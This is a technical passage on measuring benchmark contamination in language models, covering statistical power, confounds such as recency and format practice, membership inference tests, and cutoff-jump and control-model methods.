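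Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference with *DSEffi-Bench*, a set of 1,000 data-science tasks they made from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. They compared 904 tasks based on questions from before June 2024 with 96 based on later ones. Across 16 models, the average pass rate was 3.5 percentage points lower on the later tasks, with eleven models doing worse and five doing better. The models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.95).

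This encouraging result is weakened by the use of one dividing date for all 16 models. Douven lists an August 2025 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so many of the "new" tasks may predate that model's cutoff. It passed 63.5% of them, compared with 59.3% of the older ones. Mislabelling older tasks as new pulls the measured gap towards zero. If half of the supposedly new tasks were pre-cutoff, a true drop of 6 points would appear as a drop of 3. Gong and colleagues describe the comparison as a sensitivity check and don't claim that it rules out memorisation.

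Another approach is to try many dividing dates. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, collected 322 programming problems that require the program to send queries to uncover hidden information. For each year, they averaged scores on all problems from that year or later, and looked for a sudden drop as the starting year moved forward. They found none for any of the six model configurations they plotted.

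However, averaging over all later years makes a sudden drop look gradual. Suppose a benchmark has 40 problems from each year from 2018 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those from every year up to 2024 but only 40% of those from 2025. The average is 57.5% for 2018 onwards, 53.3% for 2023 onwards, 50% for 2024 onwards and 40% for 2025 alone. The 20-point drop now appears as a decline over several years that is steepest at the end, where the score is based on only 40 problems. Plotting each year separately would show the drop more clearly, though with more noise.

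Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) also report a null result in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They gave models the set-up of real economic experiments and had them pick the true finding from three options. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time. Its training cutoff was October 2023, but it was most accurate on papers published in 2024, the opposite of what memorisation should produce.

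But economists often circulate drafts for years before journal publication, so GPT-4o may have trained on earlier versions of the 2024 papers. The study also covers only 276 papers over 25 years, an average of 11 per year, so one year's accuracy can easily be high by luck.

### How many test items are enough

The *DSEffi-Bench* split shows how quickly a small newer group limits what a comparison can detect. If a model's true pass rate is p in both groups, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical size from chance alone, is

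SE = √( p(1 − p)/n_old + p(1 − p)/n_new )

The strongest models pass about 60% of the tasks, so with 904 older and 96 newer tasks this is

SE = √( 0.24/904 + 0.24/96 ) ≈ 0.053

or about 5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. That is nearly 15 points. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 7.2 points lower on the newer tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 17-point fall to a 3-point rise. That result fits substantial memorisation and none at all.

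Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 96 newer tasks. Even with a million older tasks, the standard error would be at least 4.9 points. To detect a 5-point difference reliably, researchers would need about 1,500 tasks in each group, or at least 750 newer tasks if older ones were unlimited.

Averaging over 16 models helps less than one might expect, because they all attempt the same 96 tasks. If those tasks happen to be slightly hard, most of the models will do worse.

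An augmentation gain compares two pipelines on the same test items, which removes some of the noise. Only the items where exactly one of the pipelines is right affect the gain. If b is the share that only the augmented pipeline gets right, and c the share that only the baseline gets right, then

gain = b − c

variance per item = b + c − (b − c)²

Suppose the two pipelines in the invented example differ in this way on 20% of the items in each group. With 904 older and 96 newer items, the standard error of the gap in gains would be 4.8 points. It would be 7.1 points if the pipelines were tested on separate items. The 5-point gap is therefore about one standard error, even when both pipelines are tested on the same items.

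These figures don't account for the randomness of training. A learner with 20 real rows can do well or badly depending on which rows it gets, so researchers need to repeat the whole comparison with different samples and average the results.

### How many datasets are enough

Larger test sets can't solve the whole problem, because the question is about older and newer datasets in general, and items within a dataset share a subject, labelling rules and often a history of exposure. If someone posts an entire table online, all of its rows can enter the training data together. A thousand rows from that table then give very precise information about one leaked dataset but very little about others.

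If the true gains vary between datasets with standard deviation τ, and the per-item variation within a dataset has standard deviation σ, the average gain over k datasets with m test items each has the variance

(τ² + σ²/m) / k

More test items shrink only the second term. Reducing the first requires more datasets.

The variation between datasets can be large. The gains that Seedat and colleagues found with 20 real rows had a standard deviation of about 4 points across their seven tables. Suppose gains in accuracy vary as much, and a study finds the 5-point gap using eight older and four newer datasets with 1,000 test items each. If the researchers treat all 12,000 items as independent, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and the gap looks overwhelming at nearly six times that size. If they treat the datasets as the sampled units, the standard error is

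4 × √(1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 2.4 points

The gap is now about twice the standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a sample this small. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take about a dozen datasets in each group, however many rows each dataset has.

The earlier studies also contain results that are not independent of each other. Li and Flanigan's 192 pairs come from only 16 datasets, so a test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the evidence. Codeforces problems can have hundreds of test cases each, and a program with one mistake may fail most of them. A regression that counts each test case as a separate trial will make the margin of error too small unless it corrects for this. Chen and colleagues' 1,261 findings come from 276 papers, and several findings from one experiment are likely to be right or wrong together.

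For problems from a single source, such as Codeforces, individual problems are a more reasonable unit of analysis because each has its own release date. The result still applies only to that source. Testing on more Codeforces problems wouldn't show whether it holds for medical tables or film reviews.

A simple way to test the gap at the right level, that of whole datasets, is to shuffle the release dates among the datasets, mark each pair of model and dataset as pre-cutoff or post-cutoff again, and recalculate the gap. Repeating this many times shows how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if age made no difference. In a very small study with one model, three older datasets and three newer ones, there are only 20 ways to divide the six datasets into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 5% of the time.

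## Why a drop after the cutoff, or its absence, can mislead

Even when researchers have enough datasets to rule out chance, a gap in scores between older and newer ones doesn't prove memorisation. Models sometimes do worse on newer data when they have memorised nothing, and a model that has trained on the source of every question may show no drop.

### A drop on questions that no model could have memorised

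Zhang and Stadie ran the usual comparison on questions whose answers the models should not have been able to memorise. They asked five leading models to forecast events from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and kept only the questions settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They then split each model's questions at the middle date and compared the earlier half with the later half.

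The score measures how far the model improved on a forecast that people had made before the outcome was known. If c is that human forecast, P the model's forecast and Y the outcome (1 or 0), then

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

A positive score means that the model beat the crowd. Comparing it with the crowd partly allows for some questions being harder than others.

Four of the five models scored significantly higher on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061, although they should never have seen the answers. An auditor would normally read this gap as leakage. It is nearly as large as the 0.063 improvement in forecasts that came from planting 64 copies of documents giving the outcome in the twin experiment.

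Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, since a model's knowledge goes stale after its cutoff. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. Its gap was an insignificant 0.017. When the researchers limited the questions for all five models to those months, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and the gap for GPT-5.5 shrank from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap evidently depended on how long a period the questions covered.

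The result doesn't prove that recency was the only cause. The shorter comparison is imprecise, with confidence intervals that reach 0.04 to 0.06, and the earlier questions may have suited language models better for some other reason. Zhang and Stadie take the shrinking gaps as a sign that the stated cutoffs are accurate, but this is weak evidence for GPT-5.5. Its stated cutoff is 1 December 2025, but if its training data had run into February, limiting the questions to March onwards would also have shrunk the gap, by removing the leaked questions. Still, leaks could explain all four gaps only if three different developers had used undisclosed later data.

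*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) tested recall of dated facts and found that accuracy fell as the models' cutoffs approached, probably because people have written more about older events. On a task like this, scores can start to decline before the cutoff, so the average over all the years before it will be higher than the average afterwards.

A change that coincides with a model's cutoff may have another cause. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), accuracy on questions about daily news began to fall faster around September 2021, GPT-3.5's cutoff. GPT-3.5 would have looked contaminated if tested alone, but all the models in the study showed the change, whatever their cutoffs. One possible cause mentioned in the study is that many websites began to block the programs that collect training data.

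### Harder questions and a different mix

Newer items can be harder, so Li and Flanigan checked how conventionally trained models did on each of their datasets. Zhang and Stadie report that the programming problems in *LiveCodeBench* (2024) are harder in later contests. This lowers scores on later problems even for models trained after all of them had appeared.

*Puzzling-Bench* concludes that a comparison with its newest puzzles, posted in May and June 2026, also cannot separate exposure from a change in difficulty. Three of the nine models it tested have a stated cutoff of June 2026, so they may have seen some of these puzzles. If those three also did worse on them, harder puzzles would be only a slightly likelier explanation, because a puzzle posted just before a cutoff has had little time to spread.

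An average can also fall because the mix of items has changed. *LiveCodeBench* found that some models' scores dropped sharply after the cutoff, but mainly on problems from the website LeetCode. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another site, stayed fairly steady. LeetCode solutions may be more widely copied and the models may have memorised them, or LeetCode's own problems may have changed.

Whichever is right, combining the two sites is risky. Suppose a model always solves 60% of LeetCode problems and 30% of AtCoder problems. If LeetCode's share of the benchmark falls from 70% to 40%, the model's average falls from 51% to 42%, even though it does as well as before on each site. Researchers can avoid this by comparing older and newer problems within each site, or by giving each site the same weight in both periods.

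### Practice with the format

Models may also do better on older datasets because they have been trained on the format. Developers often add exercises to the training data that resemble popular benchmarks, such as questions with four lettered options. This can raise scores on every benchmark with that layout, even if the benchmark's own questions were never in the training data. A newer dataset with an unusual layout doesn't benefit from this training.

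Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this can matter. They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some later, using the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c₀ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on the academic test MMLU and 19 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

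To correct for this, they gave every model the same practice before testing it. They fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to half a percentage point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

Heavy fine-tuning can also overwrite memorised answers, as *Contamination Means Overestimation?* found with code models, so this result alone doesn't show that the newer models' advantage came from practice. A second experiment strengthens the case for practice. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same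 answers as lettered options, the newer models moved ahead by about as much as on MMLU. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this change, unless the models had memorised the questions specifically in multiple-choice form.

This study compares older and newer models, but the remedy could be adapted to older and newer datasets. Before measuring the gains, researchers would fine-tune the language model on exercises in the formats of both groups of datasets, but not on the datasets themselves. If the gap then disappeared, unfamiliar formats would be a likely cause, although the fine-tuning might also have erased what the model had memorised. Researchers can't use this approach on commercial models that customers cannot fine-tune.

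### What scores alone can establish

Careful researchers can check for many of these causes, but Zhang and Stadie prove that one model's scores can never be enough to measure inflation. Let m be the model's observed average error on a given kind of question at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let m₀ be the error it would have made with legitimate information only. Then the inflation is

B = E[m₀ − m | before the cutoff]

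where E means the average over questions. The proof assumes that memorised answers don't make the average error worse before the cutoff and have no effect after it. It places no limit on how m₀ changes over time, because recency and difficulty could take any course. Under those conditions, the scores show only that

0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | before the cutoff]

The idea of the proof is to invent a possible explanation of the same scores for every value in this range. Choose any number t from 0 to 1, and suppose that before the cutoff

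m₀ = m + t(1 − m)

while after the cutoff m₀ = m. With t = 0, memorisation contributed nothing. With t = 1, the model would have been completely wrong on every question without it. Either way, the observed error is still m, and the inflation is t × E[1 − m | before the cutoff]. As t moves from 0 to 1, the inflation takes every value in the range. It can't go higher, because an error can't exceed 1. Scoring another million questions would give a more precise value for m but no information about t.

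For example, suppose a forecasting model's average squared error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Memorisation could have lowered the pre-cutoff error by anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is unrealistic, since answering 50% every time gives an error of only 0.25. If we assume that the model would have done at least that well without memorisation, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.10, which still includes both no effect and an effect twice the observed difference. To conclude that memorisation lowered the error by exactly 0.05, an evaluator has to assume that the model's error without memorisation would have been the same in both periods.

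The theorem holds for any score with fixed limits, including accuracy, and the same problem affects augmentation gains. In the invented pipeline, the gain was 8 points on the older datasets and 3 on the newer ones. Inflation is zero if an identical model that had never seen the older datasets would also have gained 8 points on them, and 5 points if it would have gained 3. Inflation could even exceed 8 points, because generated data sometimes lowers a score, as GPT-4's rows did on the Adult table. Researchers need a second reference to narrow the range, such as a control model or an assumption about what happens at the cutoff.

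### Memorisation without a drop

The theorem also applies to scores that stay level, such as the smooth curves Li and colleagues found in *InteractBench*, because easier newer problems can offset inflated scores on the older ones.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, found another way the drop can disappear. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted on the website arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025, and had the language model o4-mini write questions based on the papers' theorems. Each question took several steps to solve and had one definite answer. Filtering left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers. They tested eight models whose training cutoffs fell within that period, so each model could have trained on the earlier papers but not the later ones.

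They also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, and did the same with papers from an earlier benchmark. In another test, they had o4-mini reword multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia without changing the answer options.

| Questions | Models | Change in accuracy after the cutoff (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
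| Written by o4-mini, physics | 8 | +0.4 to +5.9 |
| Written by o4-mini, mathematics | 8 | −5.2 to +4.1 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, 400 of the same papers | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, earlier benchmark | 3 | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

Accuracy on the o4-mini questions rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cutoff (confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 combinations of model and subject as independent even though all eight models answered the same questions. But in mathematics, accuracy fell by 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B and by 3.5 for o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues can't explain the overall rise, but suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which lead to easier questions.

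The fill-in-the-blank questions mostly showed the opposite pattern, but the drops for the 400 papers are small. Five blanks per paper give about 2,000 answers per model, so the standard error of the difference is at least 2 points, and chance could explain any one of those drops. The larger drops on the earlier benchmark are more convincing, but they could arise partly because newer abstracts use terms that were rare in the model's training data.

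The experiment with *LiveCodeBench* avoids some of these difficulties. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of its problems with different names, settings and test values, while keeping the same method of solution. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on problems from after their cutoffs, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. If the later problems had simply needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained. Because it didn't, the result suggests that the models had been recognising the older problems by their wording. The rewriting could also have made the newer problems easier to understand, but then scores on those problems would have risen, rather than scores on the older ones falling.

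To look for a mechanism, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. They chose 40 papers that were definitely in the training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct, added other documents to make a sample of 10,000, and ranked the documents by their influence on each answer. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 papers (77.5%) when the questions were fill-in-the-blank, and for 7 (17.5%) when a language model wrote the questions.

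That is a large difference even for 40 papers, but part of it may come from the design of the questions. A fill-in-the-blank question copies most of the abstract, so it would resemble the source paper more closely than any other document whether or not the model remembered the missing words. The 17.5% is also still far above the 0.01% expected from ranking the documents at random, so the questions in different words evidently kept some link to the source paper.

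Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lack of a drop doesn't show a lack of contamination. This is right if contamination means exposure, but it is less clear that the level scores hid any inflation. If rewording a question stops a model from using what it memorised, the memorised text no longer raises its score, and an accurate test should show level scores. Zhang and Stadie describe rewording as lowering both recall and inflation. Researchers would need a matching model that had never seen the papers to find out whether exposure still helped with the o4-mini questions.

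The results also suggest that the gap in augmentation gains between older and newer datasets could depend on the prompt. If a famous table's original description and column names help to draw out memorised data, describing the table in new words might shrink the gap, even with the same model and datasets. It would be a mistake to apply the result for the reworded prompt to people who use the original one.

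### Tests that detect a text's date

Another approach is to test directly whether a text was in the training data. Membership inference tests usually do this by measuring how predictable the text is to the model, on the theory that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has seen before. These tests can be used to check whether a model saw the older datasets in an age comparison but not the newer ones, but they can mislead in the same way as the comparison itself.

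To check whether a test works, its developers need texts that the model has seen and texts that it hasn't. They have often used old texts for the first group and new texts for the second. In WikiMIA, a popular collection, the "seen" texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the "unseen" ones are from 2023 or later. A method can separate these groups by recognising the age of the texts.

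Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easy this is by using methods that never query the language model. The table shows how many of the seen texts in WikiMIA each method found while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones.

| Method | Uses the language model | Seen texts found |
|---|---|---|
| Best published membership test | Yes | 43.2% |
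| Check the dates mentioned in the text | No | 52.3% |
| Classifier based on which words appear | No | 94.7% |

Methods of this kind beat the best published results on all eight collections that Das and colleagues examined, so a high score on those collections is no evidence that a test can detect training data. The comparison doesn't prove that the published tests were responding to age.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia text held out from a model's training data with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The model had trained on neither, so a proper membership test should have found no difference, but the tests still distinguished the two sets. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that a test's apparent success also depends on how new the unseen texts are. The ROC AUC rose from 0.723 with scientific papers from August 2020, just after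 the training data ended, to 0.795 with papers from June 2023.

Choosing texts from closer dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues found that papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released that March, or a label used for submissions to a particular conference. Style can also show which group a text belongs to. *SoK* (2024) reports that, in a collection of books, one group tended to have "did not" where the other had "didn't".

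*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison of membership tests, which try to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. It used the public training data of the OLMo 2 models to find texts they had definitely seen, and matched these to unseen texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier that looked only at the words could no longer separate the two groups. The best of 18 tests reached an average ROC AUC of only 0.68. Without the matching, scores changed by as much as 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, one test's score rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. Differences in date and style can therefore hide the signs that a model has seen a text, or create false ones.

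The tests did little better than guessing on most ordinary web text, code and scientific papers, but they did much better on GSM8K, where the more effective ones averaged 0.88. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, also found results close to guessing on pretraining data. They suggest that models may learn the general distribution of their training data without memorising individual examples. If so, a membership test could fail to detect a table's rows in a model that had learned the table's averages and correlations well enough to generate useful training data.

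Researchers who use a membership test to compare older and newer datasets should first train a simple classifier to separate the two groups without using the language model. If the classifier can tell them apart, the membership test could be picking up the same differences, so researchers can't treat its result as evidence that the model saw the older data in training.

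## Using a second reference to separate memorisation from recency

Researchers can't tell from a single model's scores how much memorisation has raised them, so they need other information. Zhang and Stadie adapt two methods from economics. Regression discontinuity uses the training cutoff date, when any help from memorised outcomes should stop suddenly. Difference-in-differences uses a control model that has not seen the evaluation data to estimate how scores would have changed without memorisation.

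### A jump at the cutoff

The effect of recency on error should change gradually. Training data that ends on 30 June is only slightly less informative about the world on 2 July than on 28 June. But it can include reports of events on 28 June and not of events on 2 July. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff therefore suggests memorisation, while a slow rise does not.

Let g be the date of a test item relative to the cutoff, negative for items from before it, and let m be the model's average error at that point. The jump is

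J = lim(g↓0) m − lim(g↑0) m

or the error just after the cutoff minus the error just before it. Write m₀ for the error without memorisation and L for the amount by which memorisation lowers it. Just after the cutoff the error is m₀, and just before it the error is m₀ − L. If m₀ is the same on both sides, the subtraction leaves L. For example, if the error would have been 0.20 on both sides but memorisation lowers it to 0.15 just before the cutoff, J is 0.05. For scores where higher is better, such as accuracy or an augmentation gain, the order of subtraction is reversed.

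Researchers compare averages over a window on each side of the cutoff, such as 90 days, or fit a separate line to each side. A narrow window contains few items, while a wide one allows recency to affect the comparison again. Zhang and Stadie tested the line-fitting method on simulated forecasts whose quality changed smoothly with distance from the cutoff. Without leakage, the estimated jump at the cutoff was about zero. It was 0.039 when the simulated forecaster used 30% of each memorised outcome, and 0.065 when it used 60%.

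The method fails if something else changes on the same date, such as the rules of a contest that supplies the test problems. It also needs the right cutoff date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated cutoff is April 2024, but *LLMLagBench* reports two measured dates, September 2023 and March 2024. If a model's training data thin out in two steps, there may be two small jumps instead of one large one. Researchers can check for such problems by moving the assumed date, changing the window, and repeating the test at "placebo" dates where there should be no jump.

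J also applies only to items close to the cutoff, where two effects shrink the jump. Websites had little time before the cutoff to report events from the last few weeks, so a model may have memorised less about them than about events from a year earlier. And some outcomes, such as an election with one-sided polls, are practically certain before they are official, which legitimately lowers the error just after the cutoff.

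The main obstacle to augmentation is that there are too few datasets. A dozen benchmarks released years apart can't show what happens within 90 days of a date. The method would suit a source that publishes labelled items every week.

### Subtracting a control model's change

Difference-in-differences can use items from any distance. The estimate of inflation is

B = Δ(target) − Δ(control)

For errors, Δ is the average after the target model's cutoff minus the average before it. For augmentation gains, Δ is the gap in gains between the pre-cutoff and post-cutoff datasets. The target's cutoff defines the groups for both models.

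In the invented example, the gain was 8 points on the older datasets and 3 on the newer ones. Suppose researchers repeat the experiment with a control model that was trained on neither group.

| Language model in the pipeline | Gain on older datasets | Gain on newer datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Control | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Difference | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Memorisation can't explain the control's gap of 2 points. Perhaps the older datasets are easier to write examples for. If the same 2 points are part of the target's gap, the other 3 are inflation. Without that inflation, the target's gain on the older datasets would be 5 points instead of 8.

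The control doesn't have to be as good as the target. If it had gained 10 points on the older datasets and 8 on the newer ones, its gap would still be 2 points and the estimate would still be 3 points. The estimate also doesn't depend on the baseline score without a language model, as long as both pipelines share it. In the example, accuracy on the older datasets is 78% with the target and 75% with the control, and on the newer ones it is 69% with both. The target's lead falls from 3 points to 0, which gives the same estimate. Researchers still need the baseline to know how large the gain was.

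The estimate of 3 points is right only if the target has not seen the newer datasets, the control has seen neither group, and both models are tested on the same mix of datasets. For example, if exposure had raised the control's gain on the older datasets by 1 point, its gap without exposure would have been 1 point rather than 2, and the true inflation would be 4 points.

The hardest condition to check is that the target's gap would also have been 2 points without memorisation. Nobody can observe this directly, because the target's gains on the older datasets include any benefit from memorisation.

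*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), an earlier use of the method, avoids a second model by comparing saved versions of one model from different points in its training. It measures how performance changes on examples the model has just trained on, then subtracts the change on examples it hasn't yet trained on. This assumes that performance on both sets would have changed equally if the model had trained on neither. The approach needs the saved versions and a record of the training order, and developers of commercial models don't release either.

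### Choosing the control

A weak control can make inflation look larger than it is. Suppose the control in the example writes such poor training examples that it gains only 1 point on each group. Its gap is then 0, so the estimate rises from 3 points to 5. The older datasets may still be easier to augment, but the control is too weak to benefit.

Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem using forecasts by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Estimated inflation was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and nearly three times as large, 0.055, with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither estimate differed significantly from zero. They also tried a version of GPT-4 as the control on the programming problems of *LiveCodeBench*. Its cutoff comes before every problem, so it cannot have trained on them, and it produced inflation estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 percentage points. But its quarterly scores had a correlation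 of less than 0.4 with those of GPT-4o, the model under test. The researchers rejected it as a control because it evidently responded differently to the changing problems.

The opposite mismatch can hide inflation. When GPT-5 was the target on the same benchmark, the estimate was −11.9 points, probably because the control models improved more than GPT-5 on the newer problems for reasons other than memorisation. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that memorisation had lowered GPT-5's scores.

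The ideal control is hard to find because a model that has not seen the older data usually has an earlier cutoff and tends to be weaker. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same difficulty in comparing groups of models by cutoff, since newer models are more capable and more exposed to the test data. It avoids the comparison by testing each model on a question's original wording and on a paraphrase.

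Zhang and Stadie recommend choosing a control from the same family or generation as the target before anyone has seen the result. For Qwen3.5, they considered GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared each with Qwen3.5 on questions that none of the three could have memorised. The comparison covered how well the stated probabilities matched outcomes and the average scores on each forecasting site. GPT-5 was the closer match.

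They then checked whether Qwen3.5's advantage over GPT-5 stayed constant on clean questions. If the advantage changes by s per month, and the average dates of the two groups are Δt months apart, the estimate is off by

bias = −s × Δt

The measured s was −0.0149 and Δt was 9.5 months, which gives a bias of about +0.14, seven times the estimate of 0.020. The trend probably didn't continue in a straight line for that long, and Zhang and Stadie use the trend only to judge the direction of the bias. Still, a drift this large suggests that the better of the two candidates was not a good match.

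### A trial with planted leakage

The twin models with planted outcomes show how well these methods work when the answer is known. The scores measure improvement over human forecasts, so a positive jump means a model did better just before the pretend cutoff than just after it.

Within 90 days of that date, the jump was +0.052 for the twin whose documents included the outcomes. For the twin given the same documents without the outcomes, it was +0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. A placebo test at a date 120 days earlier gave −0.014. The method therefore detected the leakage at the right date, and the background information that both twins received did not produce a clear jump by itself.

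The 0.052 jump was a poorer guide to the size of the effect, because planting the outcomes had improved forecasts by only 0.024 on average across the questions selected for planting. Zhang and Stadie divide the jump into 0.025 from memorised outcomes, 0.015 from the leaked twin's general lean towards "no", and 0.012 that also appeared in the clean twin. None of the three parts is statistically significant on its own.

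Subtracting the clean twin's jump leaves 0.040, still well above 0.024, even though the twin matches the target more closely than any real control could. The excess comes from the lean towards "no", since both methods assume that leakage has no effect after the cutoff. In augmentation, a language model that applied an old benchmark's label frequencies to a new dataset would gain less on the new dataset, so the estimated inflation on the old benchmark would be too high.

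### Forecasts by leading models

Zhang and Stadie then tested four leading models on forecasting questions, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. Both controls have January 2026 cutoffs, so they may have memorised many of the same outcomes as the targets. This is acceptable when testing for the jump, provided that the controls' own inflation doesn't change suddenly at the target's cutoff. The table shows the jump in each target's advantage over the controls, and the smallest jump that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

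| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump at the cutoff | Smallest reliably detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the four jumps is statistically significant. A separate difference-in-differences analysis compared Qwen3.5 and four other models with GPT-5 as the control. All five did better on earlier questions than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060. After subtracting GPT-5's change, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly above zero. Two were significantly below zero, perhaps because subtracting GPT-5's change overcorrected for recency. Qwen3.5's stated cutoff is only "2026", so the researchers had to divide its questions at July 2025, which is probably within its training period. If memorisation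 helped equally before and after that date, this test could not detect it.

A cleaner comparison was possible for GPT-5.5 because the forecasting benchmark *ForecastBench* archives forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known. These forecasts cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with archived ones from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

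Moving the assumed cutoff is a useful check on this result. With the boundary 30 days later, the "before" group has 101 questions, of which 47 settled before 1 December. If the real change happened on that date, the measured jump should shrink to about

0.078 × 47/101 ≈ 0.036

and the observed figure was 0.037. At 60 days later, the prediction was 0.007 and the result 0.005. Moving the boundary earlier was less informative because few questions remained. At 60 days earlier, the "before" group had only 18, and the result didn't match the prediction.

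This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 had memorised some outcomes, but the main estimate, 0.078, depends on just 60 questions from before the cutoff. It is larger than any of the jumps at dates without a cutoff, which reached 0.048 in size. However, one of those jumps, 0.030 at the placebo date of 1 April 2026, was also significant. The estimate may also include side effects like the twin's lean towards "no", so it can't be used to correct GPT-5.5's score on all older questions.

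The smaller figure for GPT-5.5 in the table doesn't contradict this, because its confidence interval (−0.007 to 0.070) overlaps with the other one. The controls in that test may also have memorised outcomes from before December, which could raise their scores and so reduce GPT-5.5's apparent advantage.

### Programming problems

The clearest jumps on a public benchmark come from *LiveCodeBench*, which gives the contest date of each problem. Zhang and Stadie used models with 2025 cutoffs as controls. These models may have seen every problem, but their exposure shouldn't change suddenly in 2023 or 2024, so their scores show whether later contests were harder.

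Relative to the controls, the share of problems GPT-4o solved was 9.0 percentage points lower after its October 2023 cutoff than before it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drop was 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff, which is close to the later of the two dates in *LLMLagBench*. Neither model had a significant drop at the other dates tested. Changes in difficulty are therefore unlikely to explain the drops, since the problems would have had to become harder in October 2023 for GPT-4o alone and in April 2024 for Claude alone.

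The GPT-4o result is more secure than Claude's. When the researchers compared only problems of similar difficulty, GPT-4o's jump was 8.9 points and still significant, while Claude's fell to 7.9 and was narrowly non-significant. GPT-4o's jump stayed similar in size across windows of different lengths, but it was significant only with windows of at least 160 days on each side.

The same test on newer models found no clear leakage. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2 had jumps close to zero. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had an uncertain jump of 5.1 points at its July 2024 cutoff, but larger, significant jumps in April and May. Solutions to that spring's problems may have been unusually common in the model's training data, but jumps at dates other than the cutoff are not good evidence of this.

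Zhang and Stadie also tried to estimate how much GPT-4o's scores were inflated on all the older problems, by fitting a curve to its scores after the cutoff and extending it backwards. For the August 2024 version, the implied correction ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points depending on the shape of the curve and how much of the later data they used, so they report only the jump.

### What a null result rules out

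A model's scores may be inflated even if its jump is not statistically significant. In the twin experiment, sixteen planted copies produced an improvement of about 0.04, which is smaller than the smallest reliably detectable jump for any of the four leading models in the table. Sixty-four copies produced an improvement of 0.063, which only the test of GPT-5.5 could have been expected to detect. Considerable memorisation could therefore have gone unnoticed in the other three models.

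The upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than the lack of significance. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it is 0.055, so if the controls are valid, the data are hard to reconcile with a larger jump. This limit applies only to questions near the cutoff. The test doesn't cover events from a year earlier, and the model could have memorised more about those.

Augmentation studies face the same limit, and a well-matched control helps with it. Suppose the invented study has eight older and four newer datasets, and each model's gains vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the correlation between the two models' gains is ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

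4 × √(2(1 − ρ))

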